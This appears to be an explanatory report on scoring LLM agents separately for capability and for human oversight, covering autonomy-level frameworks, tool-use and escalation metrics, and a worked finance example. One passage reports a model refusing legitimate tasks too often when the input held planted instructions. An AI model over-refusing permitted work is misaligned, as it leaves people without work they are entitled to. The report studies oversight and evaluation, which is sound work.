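# Scoring LLM Agents Separately on Capability and on Human Oversight

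## What the two scales measure

Researchers and companies rate AI agents separately on how well they perform their tasks and how closely people supervise them. An agent here is a system built on a large language model that uses tools to take actions towards a goal. Suppose a company runs the same agent in two departments. In the first, the agent reads the calendar and e-mails a reminder to everyone who has a meeting the next day, and nobody checks the e-mails before they go out. In the second, it reads supplier invoices, looks up account details and prepares bank payments, but a member of the finance team must approve each payment before the agent can send it. The agent is equally good at picking the right tool and filling in the right values in both departments. The company supervises it more closely in the second because a wrong payment does far more damage than a wrong reminder.

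A single rating of how "advanced" the agent is would hide this, because it would either give both deployments the same score or make the finance department's agent look weaker. With two scales, the company can record one figure for skill, which is the same in both departments, and another for supervision, which differs. Researchers disagree about how independent the two figures are, partly because of how the scales are defined.

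### Agents, tools and capability scores

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the literature and found no standard definition of "agent". It cites OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", alongside Anthropic's, in which the language model directs its own process and tool use. The word "independently" is awkward for anyone who wants to rate supervision separately, because taken literally it would barely count the finance deployment as an agent, even though the other department uses the same software. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent more broadly as a software system that contains one or more AI models, operates in an environment and takes actions there. This definition does not specify how much supervision the system has.

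A tool is a function that the agent can call to fetch information or change something outside itself. Examples are a calendar lookup, an e-mail sender and a bank's payment interface. Each call has a tool name and arguments, which are the values the agent fills in, such as the recipient, amount or date.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Feng and colleagues' examples include OSWorld, which has 369 tasks in ordinary web and desktop applications, and TheAgentCompany, which has 175 tasks of the kind a software company employee might do. A capability score measures how well an agent performs tasks or uses tools under stated test conditions, and is often the share of tasks the agent completes.

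For an agent that calls tools, the marking can go down to the single call. Lassiter and Bent describe one such benchmark, MultiCAT-Bench, by Vyatkin and colleagues. It counts a response as correct in two cases: the task needed no tool and the agent called none, or the task needed tools and every tool and every value matched the reference answer. Accuracy is then

accuracy = number of fully correct responses ÷ number of tasks

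If a payment needs three calls (fetch the invoice, fetch the account details, create the payment) and the agent gets the first two right but enters the wrong amount in the third, accuracy gives no credit for the task. Recall, the fraction of required calls that the agent made correctly, is 2/3. If the agent also made a needless fourth call, its precision, the fraction of its own calls that were correct, is 2/4. The benchmark also measures recall for tool names alone, and the agent gets full marks on that measure because it ignores values such as the payment amount.

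Other researchers, such as AlShikh and colleagues, weight the errors. Their Tool Dexterity Index, which appears in the same survey, gives +1 for the best use of a tool, −0.5 for ignoring a better one and −1 for misuse, then divides the sum by the number of opportunities to use a tool. An agent that chooses well seven times out of ten, misuses a tool twice and overlooks a better one once scores (7 − 2 − 0.5) ÷ 10, or 0.45. A capability score therefore means little without its marking rule. It also means little outside its test conditions. A high score on calendar tasks is weak evidence of skill with invoices, so the company in the example would need to test both before claiming equal skill in the two departments.

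None of these formulas has a term for a person. The finance team could double its checks or drop them, and the agent's benchmark accuracy would not change. Feng and colleagues conclude that capability benchmarks alone cannot establish how autonomous an agent is, since a developer can change the supervision without changing the agent's capabilities or environment.

### Oversight, autonomy and agency

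Human oversight is what people do to direct, approve, monitor, correct or stop an agent. The finance team's check is an approval gate, meaning the agent cannot continue until a person agrees. The reminder deployment has much less oversight, but people still set the agent's task, can read the log of sent e-mails, and can switch the agent off.

The human oversight scale also gives an agent's autonomy level, which is how far the agent works without human involvement. Throughout this report, a higher number means less involvement.

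Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement", where involvement ranges from direct control to light supervision. Their five levels are based on the user's role, from operator at the lowest level to observer at the highest. Because the definition says "designed", the developer decides the level. Lassiter and Bent, using a definition from Bent's earlier work, treat autonomy as an agent's *capacity* to operate without external guidance. With the approval gate in place, the finance agent has low autonomy by Feng and colleagues' definition but may have high autonomy by Lassiter and Bent's, because it could send the payment unaided if the company let it. Autonomy therefore belongs on the supervision scale in the first paper and on the capability scale in the second, so two researchers who agree on every fact about an agent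 can still disagree about how autonomous it is.

Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request, which may be another AI system. An agent that consults an AI user before every step has low autonomy by their definition, but it has very little human oversight if no person ever sees the exchange. Their levels can stand in for a human-oversight score only where the user is a person.

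Agency is a third quantity, and people easily confuse it with autonomy. Here it means the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow. Feng and colleagues start from a broader philosophical idea, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, but they illustrate it with tools. One of their example agents can only call a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background of an application and works through large volumes of calculations unsupervised, so it has low agency and high autonomy. Another agent has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback before it continues, so it has more agency and less autonomy.

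A company can make an agent safer by reducing either its autonomy or its agency. The finance department could keep its approval gate, so that the agent can send money but only after someone signs off. Or it could withdraw that power, so that the agent only drafts payments and an employee enters each one at the bank. Either way, a person must act before any money moves. But withdrawing the power reduces the agent's agency, which would let the department give it more autonomy. The agent could then write drafts unsupervised, because a bad draft moves no money.

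Some published schemes already score the two separately. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) propose a rubric for organisations that build their own agents. An assessor scores each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. One is autonomy, and another is "action authority", which runs from read-only or advisory work, through creating and changing content, to executing full transactions. "System reach" runs from a single internal system to third-party systems, and reversibility is a separate dimension. The calculator agent would score 3 for autonomy and 1 for action authority.

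### The older scales of automation

Engineers graded human involvement long before language models existed, and current schemes borrow heavily from that work. An earlier approach divided work by skill. In 1951 Fitts published a list of what people did better (improvising, reasoning inductively, exercising judgement) and what machines did better (responding quickly, applying force smoothly, reasoning deductively). Sheridan later called the list obviously out of date in *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, because sensors and computers had overtaken people in several of its categories. Any division of labour based on comparing skills will become outdated in the same way as machines improve.

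Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a ten-level scale that grades control itself. They studied the remote operation of undersea vehicles, with their manipulators and sensors, and treated the operator's role as varying with the degree of automation. Sheridan writes in his book that they proposed the scale because people at the time tended to think a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance on which one to choose, and Sheridan replies in the book that the original report was never meant to give any.

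Sean Falconer, of the software company Confluent, quotes several steps of the ten-level scale in an article for VentureBeat. At level 3, the computer narrows the options to a few and the human picks one. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto an action before the computer carries it out. At level 9, the computer informs the human only if it decides to. Level 10 is full autonomy. The veto at level 6 differs from an approval gate in what happens when the person does nothing. If the finance employee is at lunch, an approval gate holds the payment until they return, while a veto window lets it through when the time runs out.

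A single ladder still combines several kinds of work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each function ranges from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can be at a different level for each. The payment agent, for example, collects invoices and matches them to orders without help, proposes which ones to pay, and pays none without a signature. A single number for the whole agent would be either an average of these levels or the level of one function, and readers would not know which.

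Parasuraman and colleagues also gave guidance on choosing a level of automation, which Sheridan and Verplank had not. Their first criterion is how the level affects the performance of the people involved, since automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can add new demands for coordination. For example, an employee who used to write payments and now reviews them may do the new job better or worse than the old one. Their secondary criteria include how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its decisions and actions are. Reliability is close to what a capability score measures. In their model, skill is therefore one of several reasons for choosing a level of automation, and the level is a separate quantity.

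The closest precedent for separate scales comes from work on unmanned vehicles and robots at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang and Messina, 2007) sets out metrics along three axes (human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity) and discusses their use in military, homeland-security and manufacturing settings. The NIST volume divides mission complexity into tactical behaviour, collaboration, planning and analysis, and situation awareness. The human-independence axis is an autonomy level as this report uses the term. Neither of the other two axes matches a capability score exactly, because they describe how hard the task and its surroundings are, while a capability score records how well the agent copes with them.

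ALFUS also uses "autonomy" more broadly, for the combination of all three axes. Falconer explains that, in this broader sense, an agent that sorts files in one folder is less autonomous than an agent that handles a complex task across the open internet, even if people supervise both to the same extent. Under the narrower usage here, the two agents have the same autonomy level but differ in task and environment. Both usages are defensible, but figures from one are not comparable with figures from the other.

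The most familiar of the older scales is J3016, the standard for driving automation from the engineering body SAE International. It has six levels, from 0 (fully manual) to 5 (fully autonomous), and it sorts driving systems by what their makers designed them to do and by who takes over when something goes wrong. The levels apply to the dynamic driving task, which consists of steering, braking, accelerating and monitoring the road. In Falconer's summary, the human must supervise at all times at Level 2. At Level 3, the car drives and the human must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the car can handle a problem itself by pulling over safely. Because the levels describe a design, a Level 2 car remains at Level 2 even if its driver is watching a film instead of supervising as the design assumes.

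From Level 3 upwards, these descriptions hold only within an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to operate, such as divided highways in clear weather by day. Software agents rarely have such a clearly defined domain. Falconer points out that the "road" for an agent with a web browser is the whole internet, where sites change overnight, and he recommends confining agents to bounded problems with a limited set of tools, data sources and actions. The finance department could define its payment agent's domain as invoices in one currency, below a set sum, from suppliers already in the ledger. The agent's autonomy level would then apply only to those invoices.

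J3016 measures capability as well as supervision, however. A manufacturer cannot reach Level 4 just by removing the driver, because the car must also be able to bring itself to a safe stop. Feng and colleagues set no such requirement for their levels, and they expressly allow that an agent with limited capability can work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks. Applying the driving levels to software agents therefore adds a capability requirement to what looks like a measure of oversight.

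A higher level on any of these ladders means less human involvement, and the same is true of some scales whose names suggest the opposite. In Liu and colleagues' rubric, the criterion for scoring autonomy is "Level of human supervision", but a score of 1 requires a human in the loop for every action, and a score of 3 means fully autonomous operation with no real-time oversight. Someone relying on the criterion's name would mistake a 3 for the tightest supervision. It is therefore safer to read the description of the lowest step on any published "oversight level" scale before comparing its scores with anything else.

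## How practitioners build and score a two-scale evaluation

*Evaluating autonomous AI agents for performance, oversight, and business value*, a guide from Weights & Biases, crosses a technical scale with a supervision scale. The company sells software for monitoring and testing AI systems, and the guide lists that software among the tools a team might use. The guide presents its levels as practical advice and reports no experiment that tested them.

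### The five-by-five grid

Each agent gets one level from each of two lists.

| Level | Technical scale | Human-oversight scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic responder: answers a question in a single turn | A human supervises every step |
| 2 | Router: classifies a request and passes it on | A human works with the agent as a collaborative operator |
| 3 | Tool-calling agent: runs external functions | The agent does routine work and escalates edge cases |
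| 4 | Multi-agent system: coordinates several specialised agents | A human approves the strategy and the agent executes it |
| 5 | Autonomous agent: breaks down goals and "operates independently" | A human monitors outcomes and rarely intervenes |

At oversight Level 3, escalation means that the agent itself decides to hand a case or question to a person. An agent can have any technical level with any oversight level, not just the one in the same row of the table, so there are 25 possible combinations. The oversight scale is another that is numbered in reverse, so Level 5 has the least oversight.

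Weights & Biases separates the scales because what an agent can do and how independently its owners let it work "don't always move together". Its example is a tool-calling agent that works under strict supervision in finance and with hardly any in a low-risk setting. It says such an agent can be at any of the five oversight levels, "depending on risk, not capability". The company with the reminder and payment agents could place both deployments at technical Level 3 on the grid, with only the oversight level differing.

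If the scales are independent, a team should be able to change one level without changing the other. Technical Level 5 doesn't allow this. Suppose an agent can break a large goal into steps and carry them out, but its owner decides to approve every step. Its oversight level falls to 1, as it should. But the agent no longer "operates independently", so it no longer meets the definition of technical Level 5 either, although its software and skill are the same. The recommended measurements have the same overlap. For technical Level 5, the guide recommends measuring whether the agent reaches goals without human prompts or corrections, and the headline figure for executives is the hours of human intervention saved.

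The guide's summary table links the two scales more closely. Under the heading "agent autonomy level", it lists the five *technical* levels and gives each a usual range of autonomy: oversight Level 2 for responders, 3 for routers, 3 to 4 for tool-calling agents, 4 for multi-agent systems and 5 for autonomous agents. These ranges cover six of the 25 cells. None of them includes close supervision of every step, though the strictly supervised finance agent seems to belong there. The ranges are only typical, and a team can still use the other 19 cells. But if many companies followed the advice, their technical and oversight levels would rise together, and a researcher who surveyed them could not tell whether skill, risk or the table had produced the correlation.

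The guide pairs basic responders with oversight Level 2, where a human is supposed to be a collaborative operator, yet it has people reviewing only 5–10% of a responder's outputs. An assessor who went by the review rate would probably choose a higher level.

The first four technical levels have a different weakness because they describe an agent's architecture, not how well it works. A router that misdirects a third of its requests is still at Level 2, and a tool-calling agent that usually picks the wrong tool is still at Level 3. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for chemistry, collects results showing that construction and performance are only loosely connected. On ChemCost, a benchmark about the cost of chemical reactions, the same models' scores rose from 2.5–4.1% to 34.6–50.6% when they worked as agents with tools. On SciAgentBench, however,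 a variant with a different tool set scored 21.0%, compared with 28.6% for the base configuration. A team can use the five technical levels to describe what it has built, but it needs measured scores to say how good the agent is.

### Measuring capability

The simplest score is task success. AlShikh, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents*, a white paper from the software company Writer, call it the goal completion rate:

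goal completion rate = tasks completed successfully ÷ total tasks × 100

In one protocol, experts in the field label each task a success or failure against criteria fixed in advance, without knowing which agent did the work.

Task success does not show where an agent went wrong, so teams also score its tool calls. Tool selection is the share of calls in which the agent chose the right tool. For the values it fills in, MultiCAT-Bench, the tool-use benchmark that Lassiter and Bent describe, has two further measures:

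argument recall = correct arguments ÷ arguments in the reference answer

argument precision = correct arguments ÷ arguments the agent supplied

If a payment needs four arguments (payee, account, amount and date) and the agent supplies five values, three of them correct, its recall is 3/4 and its precision is 3/5. The benchmark averages these figures only over calls where the agent picked the right tool. An agent that picks the wrong tool half the time can therefore get a perfect argument score, so that score is hard to interpret without the tool-selection score.

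The Tool Dexterity Index combines selection and use in one number. Besides the rewards and penalties already described, the full rubric in AlShikh and colleagues has a score of 0 for a case where the agent needed no tool and used none. Three experts independently mark the best sequence of tools for each task, and they must reach an agreement score (Fleiss' kappa) of at least 0.75. The index runs from −1 to +1, and a simple conversion moves it to a scale from 0 to 1:

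normalised index = (index + 1) ÷ 2

An index of 0.45 becomes 0.725. Scoring zero when an agent makes no tool call can lower the index of an agent that correctly leaves its tools alone. Suppose an agent makes ten perfect calls and correctly refrains from calling a tool ten times. If the assessor counts all twenty as opportunities, the agent's index is 0.5, whereas MultiCAT-Bench would mark all twenty responses correct.

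AlShikh and colleagues also rank four agent architectures, using 3,000 synthetic task outcomes. They generated these from distributions whose averages they set themselves, based on the literature and expert advice, so the ranking largely reflects their assumptions. It is not evidence about real agents, but the formulas can be used without it.

Speed is a capability measure that human involvement can easily distort. If a payment waits two hours for a signature, the agent looks slow. AlShikh and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the time an agent spends waiting for a person.

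### Measuring human involvement

For approval gates, Li and colleagues propose a mandatory human-intervention rate:

gate rate = mandatory human gates ÷ consequential decisions

Li and colleagues count a gate as mandatory if the ordinary workflow cannot continue without it. Monitoring, reviewing results afterwards and keeping an emergency stop do not count if the agent can otherwise proceed. For example, AutoLabs writes and corrects laboratory procedures, but a person must verify each one before the instruments run, so they place it below systems that run experiments without such a check. They stress that autonomy is distinct from competence, since a system may be allowed to complete a workflow and still do it unreliably.

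The gate rate depends on which decisions the team counts as consequential. If the finance department counts every invoice lookup as consequential, its rate falls even though its controls are no looser. The rate also depends on the kind of gate. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes approval before an action, review after it, and triggers that halt the agent at a risk signal such as an irreversible operation or low confidence. Approval before an action always counts towards the gate rate. Review afterwards counts only if the agent has to wait for it, so two departments with equally busy reviewers can have very different rates.

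People also step in where no rule requires it. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, asked 20 people to complete 20 web tasks each with an agent that they could pause or override. They define an intervention as an unbroken stretch in which the person is in control, and compute:

intervention frequency = number of interventions ÷ all actions, human and agent

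intervention intensity = human actions ÷ agent actions

In a task of ten actions where the user takes over twice, once for a single action and once for three, the frequency is 2/10, or 0.2, and the intensity is 4/6, or 0.67. Huq and colleagues also record how late in the task people step in and how often they hand control back. These measures distinguish users who rarely intervene but finish the task themselves when they do from those who make a quick correction and let the agent continue.

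Their published intensities warrant some caution because they don't match the totals for the whole dataset. The reported figures are 21.6% for ten set tasks and 16.1% for tasks the participants chose, so a pooled value should fall between them. But the totals, 1,476 human and 2,748 agent actions, give an intensity of 54%, or 35% if the human actions are divided by all actions.

There is a more basic difficulty with using these numbers as an oversight score. Participants intervened to correct errors, to state preferences they had left out, and to help the agent through awkward web pages. If the agent makes fewer errors, people have less reason to step in, and both measures fall even though the supervision policy is the same. The Autonomy Index in AlShikh and colleagues has the same problem:

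Autonomy Index = 1 − human interventions ÷ total task steps

The count of interventions includes approval gates, requests for clarification and corrections of the agent's mistakes. The company sets the gates, but the number of corrections depends on how well the agent works. A better agent needs fewer corrections, so it scores higher for autonomy under the same rules, and a report that gives only the combined index doesn't show why.

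Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, define a completion rate "at k" as the share of tasks the agent completes with no more than k human interventions in each. At k = 0 the agent must work alone, and with k unlimited the measure becomes ordinary task success. Plotting the rate against k shows how much success increases with each additional intervention allowed. They also report a total load, the number of interventions summed over successful tasks. Used alone, this total can make a weak agent look better than it is, because failed tasks add nothing to it.

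A raw count also mixes the work of setting an agent up with the work of running it. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes an agent for computational materials science, splits total intervention into two terms:

H = H_cap + H_run

H_cap covers one-time fixes that become reusable instructions, such as a safeguard against stopping the wrong computing process. H_run covers what people must do on every run, mainly setting the objective, steering at major decision points and deciding when to stop. The paper treats H_run as the true measure of continuing autonomy. This is reasonable for a mature system, but a company that changes its agent every month will keep needing new one-time fixes and should report both.

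The number of gates does not show how much work they cause. Weights & Biases suggest tracking the number of reviews per hour or day and the time people spend on them:

review hours = number of reviews × average minutes per review ÷ 60

A short review time may mean that the agent presents its proposals clearly, or that reviewers aren't reading them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore calls for approval times alongside how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and a quality check on a sample of reviews.

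### Escalations and other control decisions

Approval gates are the company's decision, but an escalation is the agent's. A team can score escalations as it would score a medical test, by asking how many alarms were justified and how many real cases the agent missed:

escalation precision = warranted escalations ÷ all escalations

escalation recall = warranted escalations ÷ all cases that needed escalation

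Weights & Biases' oversight metrics include the balance of true and false escalations, the timing of escalations, and the hours people need to resolve them. They don't include a count of missed escalations, so an agent could escalate one obvious case, ignore fifty others that needed escalation, and still score perfectly.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measure both kinds of error. They took 300 software and database tasks and removed or obscured information in each, leaving three to five gaps that the agent could not fill by searching or guessing. The agent can put questions to a simulated user, a language model playing the human, which gives the missing information only if the question targets a real gap. Precision is the share of questions that were relevant, and recall is the share of gaps the agent resolved by asking. Their Ask-F1 score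 combines the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that asks fifty questions to resolve four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. The formula therefore discourages agents from asking about everything. It also weights missed and needless escalations equally, though a finance department might reasonably care more about the missed ones.

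In their results, models with similar ability differed widely in their judgement about when to ask. On database tasks with all the information supplied, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 86.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 90.7%, counting a task as passed if any of three attempts worked. When they had to ask for missing information, GPT-5.3-Codex resolved 14.0% of the gaps and Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61.2%, with almost the same precision. Claude Opus 4.6's recall, the share of gaps it resolved, dropped to 34.6% on software tasks, so teams should measure escalation separately for each kind of work.

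A team also cannot infer escalation behaviour from a model's size. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) estimated the implicit threshold at which different models hand over a decision. The thresholds of two sizes of Qwen3.5 differed by 25 percentage points, and those of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38. The tests used simple two-way predictions with known penalties, so the exact gaps may not carry over to longer work. Giving models more room to reason and stating the penalty for each error brought their decisions close to optimal. An escalation score depends partly on the instructions, so a team should record them with the score.

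Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *AgentAtlas*, widen the question from escalation to the whole set of choices an agent makes about whether to continue. They argue that an evaluation should separate the outcome of a task from the quality of these control decisions and from the quality of the path the agent took. They name six control decisions:

- *Act*, when the task is clear, authorised and safe.
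- *Ask*, when a necessary detail is missing, as when a user says "reschedule the meeting" and two meetings match.
- *Refuse*, when the request is harmful or beyond the agent's authority.
- *Stop*, when the work is finished or cannot be done.
- *Confirm*, when an action such as deleting a billing profile is sensitive or irreversible.
- *Recover*, when an earlier step has failed and needs repair.

An agent that deletes the right billing profile without checking would pass an outcome test but fail on control. Mazaheri and Mazaheri assess the steps an agent takes using a list of nine failures from earlier work, including wrong tools, misread observations and endless loops. They record the source of each mistake separately from its consequence.

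They then graded 15 existing benchmarks from 0 (the benchmark does not test an aspect) to 2 (it scores the aspect directly). Nine benchmarks got a 2 for tool execution, but only two did for control decisions and none did for efficiency. The two authors assigned the grades themselves, without independent graders, and the benchmark lists in their main text and detailed table differ by three names. Changing a few disputed grades would not close the gap between nine and two.

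Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested their categories on eight models, using 1,342 written cases. Seven of the eight picked the right control decision 87–95% of the time when the prompt listed the six options. On a separate set of cases about faulty paths, Mazaheri and Mazaheri compared prompts that listed the nine failures with prompts that asked for a diagnosis in the model's own words. Agreement with the reference labels fell by 14 to 40 percentage points without the list, so part of the higher score may come from seeing the possible answers. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because nobody independently checked the method that converted free answers into labels.

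The ranking of the models also changed with the measure. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest on control decisions, at 95%, but it kept only 28% of its usefulness on legitimate tasks when the material it was given contained planted instructions, because it refused too often. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% and scored 91% on control. Mazaheri and Mazaheri warn against treating these figures as a stable ranking. Another Claude model, Opus 4.7, wrote all the cases and reference answers, there is no human-checked sample, and Haiku 4.5 may have scored higher because it agreed with a model from its own family.

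Control decisions are hard to place in a two-scale scheme because they reflect the agent's judgement, which is a kind of capability, but also affect how often a person becomes involved. An agent can correctly choose *Confirm* before every payment in a company where nobody answers the request, or wrongly choose *Act* in a company whose software blocks every payment until someone signs. Scores for control decisions are therefore best reported separately from both task success and the gate rate.

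### A worked log

The finance department can compute most of these scores from a single log. As a hypothetical example, suppose the department now requires approval only for payments above a set sum, and the agent has processed 200 invoices. It made five tool calls per invoice, 1,000 in all, and 940 were correct. Each invoice involved two consequential decisions: which account to pay and whether to release the money. Of these 400 decisions, 100 went through an approval gate. The agent escalated 60 of the other 300. A later audit found that 45 of those escalations were warranted and that the agent missed 15 others it should have escalated.

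The agent's tool-call accuracy is 940 ÷ 1,000, or 94%. Suppose 20 of its 60 faulty calls used the wrong tool and 40 used the right tool with a wrong value. Tool selection accuracy is then 980 ÷ 1,000, or 98%, and the agent filled in every value correctly in 940 of those 980 calls, or 95.9%. If the assessor counts each call as one opportunity and each fault as misuse, the Tool Dexterity Index is (940 − 60) ÷ 1,000, or 0.88, which converts to 0.94. This matches the accuracy figure, as it always does when every call earns either +1 or −1. The index adds information only where the agent overlooked a better tool or correctly used no tool.

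Task success is less certain because it depends on how the faults are distributed. If one faulty call spoils an invoice, 60 faults spread over 60 of the 200 invoices leave 140 correct, or 70%. If the faults cluster five to an invoice, only 12 invoices fail and success is 94%. The call totals don't show this distribution, so the department has to check the finished invoices.

On the oversight side, the gate rate is 100 ÷ 400, or 25%. Including the 60 escalations, people handled 160 of the 400 decisions, or 40%. Escalation precision is 45 ÷ 60 and recall is 45 ÷ (45 + 15), so both are 75%. Plain accuracy is higher, at 90%, because the agent was right about whether to escalate in 270 of the 300 ungated decisions. But an agent that never escalated would still score 80% while missing all 60 cases that needed a person.

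Now suppose the department requires approval for all 400 decisions.

| Measure | Recorded run | If every decision has a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Gate rate | 25% | Must rise to 100% |
| Tool-call accuracy | 94% | Need not change |
| Tool selection | 98% | Need not change |
| Calls with all values correct, given the right tool | 95.9% | Need not change |
| Tool Dexterity Index | 0.88 | Need not change |
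| Task success | 70–94%, pending a check of the invoices | Needs a new run |
| Escalation precision and recall | 75% each | Need a new run |
| Review time, at three minutes per gated decision | 5 hours | 20 hours at the same pace; the true figure needs a new run |
| Intervention frequency and intensity | Unknown, because the log has no takeovers | Need a new run that records them |

Adding a human sign-off raises the gate rate by definition. The tool scores can stay the same because the assessor marks the calls the agent proposed, and a later sign-off does not change them. The scores could still change in a new run. For example, if a reviewer rejects a payment, the agent has to try again, and its second attempt may be better or worse than its first.

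The new rule affects escalation more, because the 15 cases the agent missed would now reach a person anyway. An agent whose instructions mention the rule might stop escalating, which would reduce its recall to zero even though every payment would still be reviewed. The old recall of 75% comes from when the agent's escalations mattered, so the department should not apply it to the new arrangement.

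Kolluri and colleagues partly avoid the need for a new run by counting the approvals that recorded traces would have needed and assuming that a person would have granted them. In this log, every invoice would need two approvals, so the completion rate with at most one intervention would fall to zero, and the rate with at most two would equal the original task success rate. They assume approval only for successful tasks, where it is plausible, and expect that a user would reject some steps in the others. The finance department pays its reviewers to make those rejections, but it cannot tell from the log how many faulty payments they would catch. To find out, it would have to run the agent again with people at the gates, or use an assisted evaluation, which adds human help step by step until the agent reaches a set success threshold.

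## The view that autonomy is a design choice

Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can decide how autonomous an agent is. They accept that capability influences autonomy, but say that even when the model, tools and environment are fixed, a developer can give the user anything from complete control of the work to only an off switch.

### One research assistant, five roles

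Feng and colleagues make their case by imagining one agent and changing only its user's role. The agent runs on a model that can operate a computer through its screen, and it can browse the web, run code and write documents. It shares an ordinary computer with its user, who wants to know how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

At Level 1 the user is an operator. The user breaks the question into parts and starts searching, while the agent suggests queries, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. The agent may be able to plan the project itself, but it leaves that to the user and carries out its own suggestions only with approval.

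At Level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and then the two divide up the work. The agent reads and summarises reports, while the user handles the hypotheses and data analysis. The user can take over the agent's work at any moment if it gets stuck in an endless search or invents references.

At Level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, but asks the user which parts of the literature to examine more closely and whether its references are reliable. The user can pause the agent, comment on its findings and ask it to redo a step, but may not be able to edit its output or take over. A user who wants to postpone the data analysis has to tell the agent, which then rewrites the plan.

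At Level 4 the user is an approver, who can list in advance the actions that need permission. The agent displays its plan for information only. It comes back to the user when it needs a password or approval of the format it has chosen for the final report. A Level 3 agent might instead have asked what the user wanted from the report.

At Level 5 the user is an observer. The agent writes the whole report alone and works around any obstacle it meets. The user can read its activity logs and shut it down, but cannot give it any input.

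| Level | User's role | Controls the developer must provide | Example systems, as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | User does the planning; agent acts only when called or approved | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2 | Collaborator | Handover of control in both directions; shared view of progress | OpenAI Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond simple approvals | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
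| 4 | Approver | Approval of consequential actions, with conditions the user can adjust | Devin, Manus |
| 5 | Observer | Emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

By these descriptions, the finance department's payment agent is closest to Level 4, because it works by itself until a payment needs a signature. The reminder agent, whose e-mails nobody checks, is at Level 5. Adding one approval gate therefore lowers an agent by only one level, and lowering it to Level 1 requires approval of every action.

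The example systems give the argument some support. Voyager, a 2023 research agent that plays Minecraft, is at Level 5, while OpenAI's Operator, a 2025 product, is at Level 2. If autonomy simply followed capability, the newer system would probably rank higher. However, the two work in very different environments. Mistakes matter less in a game than on a shopping website, where they can cost money, so the comparison doesn't isolate the developer's choice as the example of the imagined research assistant does.

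Developers can have good reasons to keep a capable agent at a low level of autonomy. Users may want to practise a skill, or an organisation may need a person who can answer for a decision. Feng and colleagues recommend Level 1 for expert work where errors are costly, and Level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions. They think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. Their exceptions are closed environments, where mistakes cannot reach the outside world, and tasks so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse.

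### High automation with high control

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. He blames Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for spreading it and says the levels of driving automation repeat the mistake. He proposes two dimensions, human control and computer automation, and wants designers to aim for a high level of both in many cases.

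His most detailed example is pain relief in hospital. A morphine drip that delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals is low on both dimensions. A machine that sets doses using the time of day and body sensors has more automation but gives the patient little control, and its sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. A pump with a trigger gives the patient high control with little automation. Because patients could overdose, a lock prevents another dose for six to ten minutes and limits the total over one to four hours. In the design high on both dimensions, the patient still squeezes a trigger, but the machine calculates a suitable dose for that patient and disease. A hospital control centre monitors hundreds of these pumps.

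Shneiderman uses "control" to mean the ability to steer the result, which may take very little involvement. In his example, a phone camera sets focus and exposure automatically, but a photographer who dislikes its choice can touch another point on the screen, which takes a second and decides what the picture shows. The five user roles still form a single ladder, and the user loses means of control at each step up. A developer who follows Shneiderman would ask whether a Level 4 agent could offer some Level 2 controls, such as a takeover button that the user seldom presses.

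His automation dimension doesn't measure capability either, since a camera that usually focuses on the wrong thing is as automated as one that usually focuses on the right thing. His framework therefore supports the claim that a designer can automate more of the work without removing the user's means of steering it, which is narrower than the claim that skill and supervision are separate.

Shneiderman also accepts that the task limits the choice. Airbags and pacemakers must act faster than a person could intervene, while people who play the piano want to do it themselves. Too much automation or too much human control is dangerous. His example of excessive automation is the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. Its designers believed that it could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026)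 restates the two dangers as over-automation and over-control. Shneiderman illustrates his dimensions with familiar products but offers no way to score them. He says later research should develop objective measures of control and autonomy.

### Turning the choice into behaviour

Feng and colleagues sketch five versions of their research assistant but do not build them. Other researchers have changed the human role in working agents. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a user experiment with three versions of a messaging agent. One needed approval for every message, one sent every message by itself, and one deferred to the user when it detected a risk.

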